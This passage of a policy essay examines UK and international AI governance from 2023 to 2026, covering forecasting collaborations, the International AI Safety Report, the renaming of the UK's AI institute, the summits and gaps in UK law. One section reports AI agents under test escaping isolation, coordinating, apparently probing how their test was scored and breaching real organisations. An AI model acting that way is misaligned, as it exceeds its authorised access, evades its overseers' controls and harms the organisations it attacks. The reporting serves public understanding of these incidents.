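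Some sceptics were still worried enough to want action. One said that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". A minister could use that position when making policy. It amounts to an incompletely theorised agreement, although one participant's remark does not show how many others would have accepted it.

### How far the result carries

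Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which group fared better in the exercise. One suggested that people who predict a break with history inevitably need a longer argument than people who expect continuity. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters was a strong sign that it was weak.

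Superforecasters may be less authoritative here than the second reader assumed. Most evidence of their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and in one large comparison the average question was open for 214 days. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more, which weakens the case for deferring to them about timing but tells us much less about whether very capable AI would kill everyone.

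FRI had no comparison group that made forecasts without the discussions, so it could not separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news. It also chose participants because they disagreed, and partly because they were good collaborators, so a random group of experts might behave differently. Experts who doubt that AI will cause extinction do not necessarily work on discrimination, and a project with AI ethics researchers would have to deal with disagreements about values and power that forecasts for 2030 cannot resolve.

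The method has a somewhat better record elsewhere. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Several had learned when each side's theory holds. Those scholars could often run a study together and see the result, whereas most of FRI's questions will stay open until 2030 and the main one until 2100.

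### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. The UK's AI institute hosts the secretariat, and the UK government has agreed to keep providing it until the participating countries agree on a long-term host.

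The writers review existing research on general-purpose AI and make no policy recommendations. The interim report and the published procedures suggest the following sequence:

1. Participating governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel.
2. Panel members comment on the proposed scope.
3. Bengio and a group of writers draft the text.
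4. Panel members comment on the full draft, and the chair and secretariat try to get them to agree.
5. If they cannot agree, the chair decides.
6. Panel members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

The panel includes both academics and officials. The members listed in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) include Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the British department responsible for AI. Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, helped run a research funding agency and described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts (Silicon Republic, *'The stakes are high'*, 2025).

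Nominating a panel member does not give a government a veto. The panel provided "technical feedback only", according to a November 2025 update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report*. The announcement of the 2026 edition by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) says its expert writers had full discretion over its content.

The 2026 edition's contributors come from both communities. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer, co-wrote *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, and contributors Charlotte Stix and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have each published proposals for cooperation between the fields. Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton are on the list, but so are Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake. Outside organisations also took part, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page lists four Australian contributors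 from civil society and industry.

### How it handles dissent

The writers have to deal with two kinds of disagreement. When experts in general are divided, the text should explain where and why, and present the debate objectively, following the procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) guidance. When a panel member objects to the text itself, the member can record the objection in a footnote or appendix. The first rule is more valuable to a minister, who can learn why two respectable advisers gave her opposite answers.

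In theory, this is critical bridging, because people with different views write one document and must state what divides them, but how it works in practice is less certain. Only panel members have the right to a footnote, so a charity that commented on a draft would probably need a member to take up its objection. Readers also cannot tell from the finished text which disagreements the writers resolved by argument, which by choosing vaguer words, and which the chair decided.

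The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council for a United Nations panel should be able to change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote and should record dissent. A vote would show how much support a passage had and might make governments more committed to the result. But it would also allow a majority to alter a scientific finding it disliked, which Bengio's panel cannot do.

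### From thirteen kinds of risk to eight

The scope changed considerably between the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the 2026 edition. The table compares the risks that had a section of their own:

| Edition | Risks with their own section |
|---|---|
| Both | Harmful fake content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; unreliable products; loss of control; effects on jobs |
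| 2024 only | Bias; unequal access between countries; market concentration; environmental damage; privacy; copyright |
| 2026 only | Loss of human autonomy |

The number of sections fell from thirteen to eight. The three subjects closest to extreme risks (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control) each had a section in both versions, so their share rose from 3 in 13 to 3 in 8. Counting sections is a crude measure, since they differ in length and bias can still come up under another heading. Present harms also remain well represented, because fraud, fake sexual images and lost jobs are all happening now. But six subjects central to AI ethics lost their own sections, and only one new subject was added.

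*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official announcement carried by PR Newswire, describes the 2026 edition as an assessment of "emerging risks". There is a reasonable case for that focus. Researchers have documented bias in AI for years, while the evidence on loss of control is thin and changes quickly, so officials may need more help with it. A shorter list of risks also lets the writers cover each in more depth.

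The argument against leaving subjects out is the one critics made about the Bletchley agenda, that a subject left to other processes may get no new rules there. A finance minister who reads that a report covers AI "safety" may also assume that the missing subjects are minor. Like the summit, the series also leaves out older, simpler programs, and it would do so even if it had kept its section on bias. The writers could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by listing the subjects they left out and naming a good source on each.

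The authorship is also open to objection. Bengio signed both public letters of 2023 and makes the final decision when the panel disagrees, and the government that chose him also provides the secretariat. But the contributors include people who doubt many warnings about extreme risks, the rules require the writers to describe such doubts fairly, and the writers control the content. These are good safeguards for what the text says about loss of control, but they protect less against a narrow choice of subjects. A document can describe every disagreement about biological weapons impartially and still have no section on privacy. Minutes showing who proposed dropping the six subjects, and who objected, would help readers judge whether the contributors from AI ethics had any real influence over the scope.

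### When nobody changes their mind

The three formats produce different results when participants still disagree at the end. A public panel can still recommend a policy, because its members can say how much risk or delay they would accept without settling the experts' dispute. An adversarial collaboration gives officials a list of the facts that would matter to each side and some confidence that the disagreement is genuine. The International AI Safety Report gives governments one account of the evidence to argue from, even where its writers had to describe a dispute they could not resolve.

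| Format | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel | 11 members of the public | One call and about three and a half days |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 forecasters and experts | Eight weeks; median of 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for the concerned group |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, a government-nominated panel and a secretariat | Six months for the interim report; about a year between full editions |

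At seven hours a day, the People's Panel took roughly 300 hours of its members' time. FRI's project took about 1,200 if the medians are typical. Neither figure includes the time staff spent preparing, moderating and writing up the discussions.

Costs are harder to compare, because the organisers have said more about who paid than about how much. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two Cambridge research programmes supported the People's Panel, Open Philanthropy funded FRI's project, and the British government provides the Report's secretariat. The Report is almost certainly the most expensive of the three, since it needs permanent staff and is redone every year. A single department could probably afford to run a panel before a major decision, though it would have to pay for facilitators, travel and a venue.

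Time may limit officials more than money does. If a government has eight weeks to test a new model before release, an adversarial collaboration like FRI's would take all of that time, so AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers would have to hold it beforehand and agree which test results would make each side change its advice. A public panel could meet in the same period to consider how long a release should wait when the results are unclear. The Report could help the testers decide which methods to trust, but they would need other sources for the hiring test because the Report no longer has a section on bias.

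## The UK's AI institute and the later summits, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and ministers promised that it would study present harms, such as bias, as well as extreme risks. In February 2025, they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Meanwhile, the hosts of the summits after Bletchley gradually widened the agenda and let in many more people.

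### What the institute was meant to study

Officials promised that AISI would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which they called the most unlikely (the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In the founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they set out four areas for the first tests:

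- **Misuse:** whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, acquire weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale.
- **Societal impacts:** whether it manipulates people, invades their privacy, gives biased answers or adds to systemic discrimination.
- **Safeguards:** how easily an attacker can get round a model's protections.
- **Loss of control:** whether it can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

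Officials expected to do some of the testing for societal impacts after a model's release, using data on how people used it and reports of problems. This was close to what ethics researchers wanted. Officials planned to build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and two British research programmes on responsible AI. They also mentioned, as possibilities, tools for finding bias in training data and a way for the public to report harm.

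AISI was not a regulator. It would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. It also inherited the taskforce's advisory board, none of whose members worked mainly on AI ethics.

By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers, and Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead its work on societal impacts. A cognitive neuroscientist is well qualified to study whether chatbots manipulate people, but less clearly qualified to study discrimination in housing or welfare. The institute's evaluation plan listed societal impacts and misuse among the areas to test before release. Under misuse, it gave priority to chemical and biological capabilities and to cyberattacks.

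### Twenty grants for research on AI in society

AISI's most open invitation to outsiders was a grants programme on "systemic AI safety", which the government announced at the Seoul summit in 2024. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defined the term as understanding and reducing the broader risks to society from the use of AI, beyond what a single model can do. This is close to a sociotechnical approach, and the institute invited civil society to apply alongside universities and companies.

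The programme started with £4 million, which was due to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 applicants asked for money. Over 150 outside reviewers chose a shortlist of 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI picked the 20 winners, who received up to £200,000 each. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* gives the title of every project. Sorted by title, they fall into roughly these groups:

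| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How AI agents act and make decisions | 5 | Competition and cooperation between agents in games |
| High-stakes uses | 5 | Language models in clinics |
| Work and public services | 3 | Protecting workers from systemic risks |
| Privacy and confidential data | 3 | Models that work out where someone took a photograph |
| Misinformation | 2 | False content during security incidents |
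| Accountability and learning from failures | 2 | How to investigate AI incidents |

Many of these projects concern present harms. One winner was Gina Neff, who kept a diary of the Bletchley week. One project was to develop training for union workers about AI risks. Another paired the roboticist Nick Hawes with the philosopher Ruth Chang to study how AI should make hard choices.

None of the 20 project titles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness, although some teams may study these subjects. Universities led 17 of the projects, and no trade union or campaign group led any. AISI made the final selection, so civil society could propose research but had no vote on what to fund.

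### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. AISI would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The UK government's release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said in the same release that its work "won't change".

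Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He argued that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, mainly the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which appears to be the competition that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was preparing in 2023. In a statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said that security had always been the team's priority.

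That last claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased output and systemic discrimination under one of four areas for testing. Kyle may have fairly described how AISI's staff spent their time, since weapons and cyberattacks were early priorities. If so, the government had promised work on bias that the institute did little of, and it dropped that promise when it renamed the institute.

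The replacement programmes are also not equivalent to AISI's work, because AISI had access to companies' unreleased models. A competition usefully pays people to develop remedies for bias, but winning does not give them that access. Moving this work to another part of the department therefore took it away from the people best placed to test for bias.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for the harms AISI had dropped. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes both men but no AI safety researcher. The closest thing to a response from the safety side was in the government's press release, where Hogarth said the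 institute had focused on security from the start and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, promised to keep working with it. Neither was independent, because Hogarth chaired the institute and the release also announced a partnership between Anthropic and the government.

Safety researchers had less reason to object. The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle wrote in his letter that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The remit also still covered some present harms, including fraud and sexual abuse images. Kyle had included crimes and threats to national security but left out unfair treatment, such as a benefits office using AI to refuse a claimant unfairly.

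Rachovitsa adds in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to "unequal outcomes". She concludes that the institute now deals only with security. This goes a little too far. AISI announced the 20 grants under its new name, so most likely after these changes, and several of the projects concern work or privacy. The new wording still matters because applicants will probably propose research that fits the terms on the institute's website.

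### What the institute does in late 2026

By late 2026 AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, and American companies were giving it major models to examine before release. Its most prominent subject was loss of control. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, told a committee of MPs around the start of December that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. He based this partly on an AISI briefing, which he asked the institute to publish, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI was also preparing international standards for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

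According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the October budget gave the institute another £120 million, 30 times the first round of systemic safety grants. The government also announced £165 million for work on AI and biological threats. Among present harms, job losses received the most visible new money. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change work (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and techUK lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. None of the budget measures that techUK highlights deals with discrimination.

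These sums show that an official in 2026 could get much better public advice on how well a model could help a bioterrorist than on how it treated job applicants. Work on extreme risks did not necessarily take money from work on bias, because ministers might have spent nothing on bias anyway.

### Four summits compared

The renaming came in the same week as the third international summit, in Paris. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares the summits up to New Delhi, as does Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data in the *Deccan Herald*. Neither covers Seoul in detail.

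| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier AI, mainly misuse and loss of control | Frontier risks and safety research | Public-interest AI, innovation and investment | Access to AI, sovereignty and local innovation |
| Who could attend | About 150 invited people | Not described | Restricted access to the main summit | General public, but not on the leaders' day |
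| How outsiders could contribute | 24 official events; the separate AI Fringe | Not described | Steering committee, working groups and side events | Working groups, expert groups and accredited events |
| Main result | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Voluntary safety commitments by 16 companies | Statement that Britain and the United States did not sign | Declaration by more than 90 countries |
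| Criticism from AI ethics and civil society | Narrow scope; too few people affected by AI | Not described | National industry and investment drove the agenda | Public sessions had little effect on decisions; human rights neglected |
| Criticism from people concerned with extreme risks | Too few organisations invited | Not described | From the British government only: avoided harder questions about safety | Not described |

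The bottom row has little in it partly because Hickok and colleagues, like Tennison, argue for a stronger civil society. Safety researchers might have judged the same events by whether governments agreed to test dangerous models, and might have ranked them differently.

The British government said it did not sign the Paris statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on the global governance of AI and did not address "harder questions" about national safety. Safety researchers could have made the second complaint too. Rachovitsa offers another explanation, that Britain was aligning itself with the priorities of President Trump's new administration, which also refused to sign. Britain's renaming of its AI institute that week fits her explanation, as does the fact that both governments later proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes.

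However, Rachovitsa also reports that the United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead them. If ministers had only wanted to follow Washington, they would probably have stayed out too. The two explanations could both be true, since a government can find a text weak and also find it convenient to agree with an ally. The other members rejected the proposed name, according to Rachovitsa, but the network has still dropped the word "safety" from its name. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

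### Did more participation bring more influence?

Summit organisers created many more ways to take part between 2023 and 2026. For the Paris summit, they set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government, though Hickok and colleagues say the groups' effect varied. For the New Delhi summit, the Indian government also accredited events run by other organisations, and Hickok and colleagues held one for more than 400 people. But civil society could not attend on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

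Hickok and colleagues conclude that outsiders are increasingly invited to speak but are still largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions. They found little connection between the main outcomes of the New Delhi summit and the discussions there among academics and civil society. They call for "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society discuss the same questions together. Separate tracks are another case of compartmentalised coexistence, here between the public and decision-makers.

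Tennison's organisation helped to coordinate the letter against the Bletchley summit, and she still calls the summit exclusive. In retrospect, though, she thinks it came closest to securing concrete government commitments with real demands on technology companies, and to bringing the advocates of AI face to face with their critics. She also thinks the few civil society participants visibly influenced the chair's summary. Her opinion deserves some weight because she had no obvious motive to flatter the organisers.

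It is still only an opinion, and the influence she describes was on a summary of the discussion. The Bletchley Declaration barely changed the division of work that officials had chosen. A small meeting can give each participant more time with a minister, but it can also exclude everyone who would have raised an awkward subject.

The New Delhi declaration covers wider access to AI and support for local innovation, which many participants from poorer countries wanted. The Indian government wanted these themes too and would probably have included them whoever attended, so they are weak evidence of participants' influence. A better test would be to check whether any recommendations that the host initially opposed reached the final text. Hickok and colleagues note that the working groups' results are public, so part of this comparison is possible.

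Four summits cannot show how much influence an extra seat or working group brings, because each had a different host and the politics changed between them. The Paris summit, for example, took place soon after Trump returned to office, and his vice president, J. D. Vance, gave one of its most prominent speeches. The summits do show that broad participation is not enough, because New Delhi had the broadest and critics still found its decision-making closed.

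### Did the wider agenda push out extreme risks?

The summits came to focus less on extreme risks, and in New Delhi governments concentrated on access, sovereignty and resilience. A safety researcher could fairly complain that the only regular meeting of leaders on AI had lost its original purpose.

At the Paris and New Delhi summits, commercial promotion seems to have taken attention from both AI ethics and AI safety. Tennison thinks that the French hosts mainly wanted to promote national innovation and attract investment, and that the Indian government wanted to promote AI adoption. Hickok and colleagues found that the New Delhi declaration did not address human rights and had no mechanism for tracking voluntary promises. The Paris summit did produce Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with €400 million over five years. This is about €80 million a year, which Tennison compares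 with more than $200 billion invested in AI during 2025.

Work on extreme risks also continued elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report appeared every year, the network of institutes kept testing, and AISI's budget grew. A subject may get less publicity but more staff when a government moves it from a summit to a permanent institute. The organisers of the Bletchley summit left discrimination to other processes, and it received no comparable institution.

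### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva, but its role became certain only during the New Delhi meeting. The United Arab Emirates announced it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but by March 2026 nobody had confirmed this. The series has no permanent secretariat and no open procedure for choosing hosts, so charities find it hard to plan, raise money or get involved before the host has fixed the agenda.

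Tennison hopes that Switzerland's neutrality will allow bolder agreements and that its experience of direct democracy will make it a champion of the public. She warns that another round of last-minute planning would ruin the opportunity. Hickok and colleagues worry that fewer people from poorer countries may be able to attend a meeting in Geneva than one in New Delhi. They want the host to publish a clear procedure for receiving outside contributions and using them in the results.

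The summit is separate from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, which was due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. A UN panel of 40 researchers published its first assessment of AI shortly before that meeting. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. Officials will therefore have at least two international agendas to influence in 2027, and a small charity may have to choose between them.

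### When agents under test attacked real organisations

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

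Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. A malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Breese notes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that by October, news organisations had also reported attacks by AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

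The breaches are present harms, because real organisations have already suffered them. They killed nobody and did not permanently end human control, so they are not in themselves extreme risks. But AI safety researchers had long warned that capable systems might pursue a goal by unauthorised means, and here that happened outside the laboratory. The incident is therefore useful both to people who want evidence from systems in use and to those who worry about future systems.

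The incidents are relevant to one of the best cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whether AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Breaking into a company's database is a smaller achievement, so a sceptic from that project could reasonably raise her estimate of the danger only a little, but she could no longer say that all the evidence of uncontrolled behaviour was theoretical.

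The incidents also complicate the case for outside testing before release, one of the measures both communities are most likely to support. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control. A ban on release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the test itself caused the damage. Rules for testing would also have to cover how testers isolate a model, how quickly they must warn the victims of a breach, and who pays.

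Other cases also involve both ethics and safety concerns. Breese counts a false intelligence report produced with AI among the technology's existing harms, although the danger was that it could have led to war. Around the start of December, Burnham said that the speed and nature of an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suggested the use of AI. Investigations were continuing. If he is right, a capability that safety researchers test for has harmed the department that ethics researchers often have in mind when they write about welfare algorithms.

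Civil society groups responded mainly by asking for duties on AI companies. After Narayan promised stronger protections in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the proposed incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and power companies, and not to developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Safety researchers who want to learn from near misses would probably make the same criticism.

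The agreement has limits. A law requiring companies to report escaped agents would help with another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not help someone treated unfairly by a working, authorised and well-secured system. The incidents have given both communities more reason to support control of advanced models, but they have given the safety community no new reason to spend time on hiring software.

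### Parliament's view

A House of Lords committee's 2024 report on large language models warned about apocalyptic fears and asked for attention to present harms. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, asked for a law that covered both kinds of risk.

The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Witnesses also described advanced models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and the committee used OpenAI's July incident to show that AI can override instructions (Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*).

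The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI bill and a new regulator, with stricter duties for riskier systems. It also proposed banning some uses after a public consultation on the details. These include subliminal manipulation and, at least in some form, the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

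The committee had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, where witnesses included campaigners, academics, companies and regulators. Not all of them thought new law was essential. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that the problems in its area were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

Civil society groups seem to have had more success with Parliament than at the summits. On 3 September, Open Rights Group called for an independent watchdog that could block the use of an AI system (MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026)). Eleven days later, the committee asked for a regulator with strong powers. The committee had almost certainly settled its text before Open Rights Group's call, so the call can hardly have caused the recommendation. Privacy International,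 however, had given written and oral evidence.

### Where the law stands

Britain had no general AI law at the start of December 2026. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Most of the relevant law applies when an organisation uses a system, so it falls more on the buyer, such as an employer or hospital, than on the company that built the system. AI companies work with AISI voluntarily. The institute has no statutory power, and regulators cannot test a model before release or block its release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

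The government had promised a bill on the most powerful models. A witness to the parliamentary committee expected it to be very narrow because ministers had described it as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The bill did not arrive, and in the autumn of 2026 Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

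That argument is weak. John Buyers, a technology lawyer whose comments Breese reports, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on other people's work without permission may have to pay the owners, but probably commits no crime. British copyright law also offers little protection against models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI, Getty had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

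Narayan's position soon shifted, at least in tone. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He discussed social harms before advanced AI, and mentioned the ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without consent. He also compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has the experts but no law to enforce.

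Ministers may soon change this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October they proposed a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's (2026) critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. When Downing Street described the bill in December, it emphasised essential services, data centres and the reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours, and did not mention such a power. Even if the clause passes, inspectors acting under a cyber security law will probably look for hacking ability before discrimination.

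The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due on 14 November but had not appeared when Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) came out on 1 December. The organisations and experts who signed the letter feared the silence reflected a systematic neglect of human rights. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

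At about the same time, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and named human control as the central principle of his policy. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the announcement. The contrast with the government's late answer is only weak evidence for the distraction claim as it applies to officials' time, because the government also replied late to a Commons committee in 2023, and ministers may have delayed this answer while they decided whether to introduce a bill.

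A job applicant unfairly rejected by an employer's AI system can still use existing discrimination and data protection law, but only if she finds out that the employer used AI. Neither she nor AISI can make the developer test the model for bias.
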